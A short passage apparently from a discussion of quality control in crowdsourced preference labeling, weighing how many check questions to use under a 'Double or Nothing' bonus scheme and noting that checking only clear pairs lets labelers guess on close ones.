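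Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that realistic questions influence behaviour more strongly. But the annotators who passed may have been more careful from the start, so the comparison is better evidence that these questions identify good annotators. They suggest using between a few tens and a hundred check questions, which would be too many for Double or Nothing, because even if the key were right about 95% of the pairs, a flawless annotator would have only a 21% chance of getting through 30 of them without losing the bonus.

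Choosing only clear pairs as check questions makes the answer key more reliable but weakens the incentive to skip. Double or Nothing discourages guessing on a close pair because that pair might be a check question. Labelers who realized that only clear pairs were checked could guess on every close pair without risking their bonus.
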